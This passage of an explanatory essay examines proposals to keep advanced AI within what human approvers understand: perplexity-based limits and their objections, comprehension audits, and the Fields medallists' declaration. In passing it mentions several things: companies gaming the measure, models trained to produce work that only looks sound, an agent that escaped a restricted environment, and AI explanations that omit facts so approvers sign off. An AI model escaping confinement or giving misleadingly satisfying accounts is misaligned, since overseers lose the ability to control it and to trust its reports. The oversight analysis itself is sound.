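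More fundamentally, such a limit would not necessarily keep AI within what an approver can check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude would already take one person decades to read, so a limit at or above the level of today's models would still permit superhuman outputs. OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a weaker requirement than understanding what they produce.

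The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn, and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The geometric mean of these probabilities is ¼, and perplexity is one divided by this, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*.

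OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki says most methods for building AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. A shared measure of progress in that process could therefore inform safety standards across companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

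### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

It misses whatever a model learns after it has finished predicting text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and so on. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

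| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability, not its maximum.

Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy every limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could instead change its training data or how it splits text into tokens, which could leave auditors unsure whether it was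 cheating.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that he thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely to cause misaligned behaviour, and that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to produce work that only looks sound, so a badly chosen limit could leave approvers with outputs that are no less capable and harder to trust.

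Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than set a single limit. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, since they can't otherwise check unreleased models.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, expected several of the same problems and still support a perplexity limit. They argue that even an incomplete standard would slow progress somewhat, and that companies could add to it later. They worry more about an "overhang", in which researchers keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevents their use. A company that broke the limit, or stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly, so they would also limit research into the methods.

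Kaplan's measures are a better guide to what a model can do than perplexity alone. But none of them tests whether the person approving a model's work understands it, and a limit meant to preserve meaningful sign-off would have to test that.

### Testing whether the approver understands

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a test for AI developers. Independent auditors follow a company's research and choose an important piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. The work may consist of hundreds of code changes by AI agents. The auditors then question the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from an AI, much as a student defends a thesis.

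The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone responsible understands each key aspect.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work until it has fixed the problem, and the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until then. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's permission to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add further safeguards. This differs from ordinary sign-off because the approver has to demonstrate her understanding, and because everyone knows beforehand what happens if she can't.

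Bodkin and colleagues found no published assurance system for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on such evidence. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The person could do this without understanding the result. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

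Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem but will usually miss an isolated one. If nobody understands 20% of a company's projects and auditors examine ten chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that nobody understands. If the share is 2%, the chance is about 18%. Auditors can improve on this by choosing the projects that matter most. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check their work more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did so.

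The audits seem best suited to work that people could understand but no longer bother to. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its content exceeds what experts can grasp. Auditors of superhuman work would have the same difficulty as the team, because they would need to recognise a wrong explanation. Passing an audit would not establish that the work was sound, since even Dissanayake and colleagues' advanced programmers missed many defects in code they could understand.

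The proposal also exempts things that nobody in the field understands. Teams don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or know more about how neural networks work than the rest of the industry does. Every project would fail without this exemption, but it also means the standard can fall over time. For example, if engineers everywhere stop understanding how AI-designed chips work, someone will propose exempting chips too, and refusing could mean giving up the chips.

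### Mathematicians who want more than a correct answer

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration in which they demand understanding even when an answer is right. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as only a tool for reaching insight and a rough measure of it.

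第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) gives more of their reasoning. Solutions used to bring new ideas, which mathematicians explained to each other and simplified until students could learn them. AI companies have announced some solutions too hastily for anyone to write them up properly, identify what is new or credit earlier work. Mathematicians also give students problems partly to train them, so if machines supply the answers, fewer people may be able to develop the ideas.

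The medallists' argument gives a reason to require understanding, which is that it maintains a supply of people who could judge the next piece of work. They do not claim that a theorem nobody understands is unsafe to use, and an engineer who needs only to know that a statement is true could rely on a checked proof and ignore their complaint. But an organisation that approves work only on the basis of checks may find after ten years that nobody on its staff can write a specification or tell when the checks have left something out.

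Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups already took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. He expects groups of people to interpret what an AI produces, as they have with long human proofs. Bodkin and colleagues' audits similarly test a team instead of a single approver.

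Mathematics can also afford to wait. A theorem will be just as true after people have spent five years working out why.

### What it costs to refuse whatever nobody understands

Waiting does more harm when somebody needs the result. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and a rule against using what nobody understands would have kept it from patients all that time. Medicine often relies instead on trials, which can show that a drug works without showing why. If an AI designed a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying its use for five years after successful trials to study its mechanism could lead to 5,000 deaths. The same delay before any trials would be easier to defend, because nobody would yet know whether the drug saved people or harmed them.

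Benefits can be large even when the AI's task is ordinary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says in the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement that not taking medication as prescribed causes over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical spending. He has a product to sell, and automatic renewals would prevent only part of that spending. Still, a renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore, and some patients who can't easily see a doctor will otherwise go without their medication. If a rule required physicians to approve every renewal forever, they would have to catch enough errors to outweigh the lost benefits.

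Competition makes it harder for AI companies to keep refusing to use research they don't understand. Suppose each of two companies values being the only one to use such research at 4, neither using it at 3, both using it at 2, and being the only one to refrain at 1. Each company then gains by using the research whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

An agreement can change this only if each company can tell whether the other is keeping it and can respond when it isn't. OpenAI says it needs shared rules for this reason. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November. These pauses show that companies will accept some loss on their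 own, but a rule against using any work their staff can't follow might require far more than a few weeks' delay.

Such a rule would also give companies a strong reason to ask the AI for explanations that approvers can follow, since an output could take effect only when an approver understood it. Suppose an AI designs a bridge and explains that an extra cable steadies the deck in strong wind. The approver follows this and signs, but she doesn't understand the design the company will build, because the explanation omits that the cable's tension depends on the temperature and that the cable makes the swaying worse on very cold days.

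Simplifying a proof for students is not a problem when mathematicians do it, because they know the full argument and can tell what they have left out. But an approver of superhuman work sees only the simplified version. If developers train the AI on whether approvers feel satisfied, its explanations may become more satisfying without becoming more accurate.

A company can partly test for this by asking the approver to use the explanation. She could answer 20 yes-or-no questions about how the bridge will behave in situations the explanation doesn't mention, and engineers could compare her answers with a detailed simulation. If she gets only 11 right, she has done little better than guessing and has learned little from the explanation, however clear it seemed. The test covers only the situations someone thinks to include, so it could miss a problem that appears only on a very cold day.
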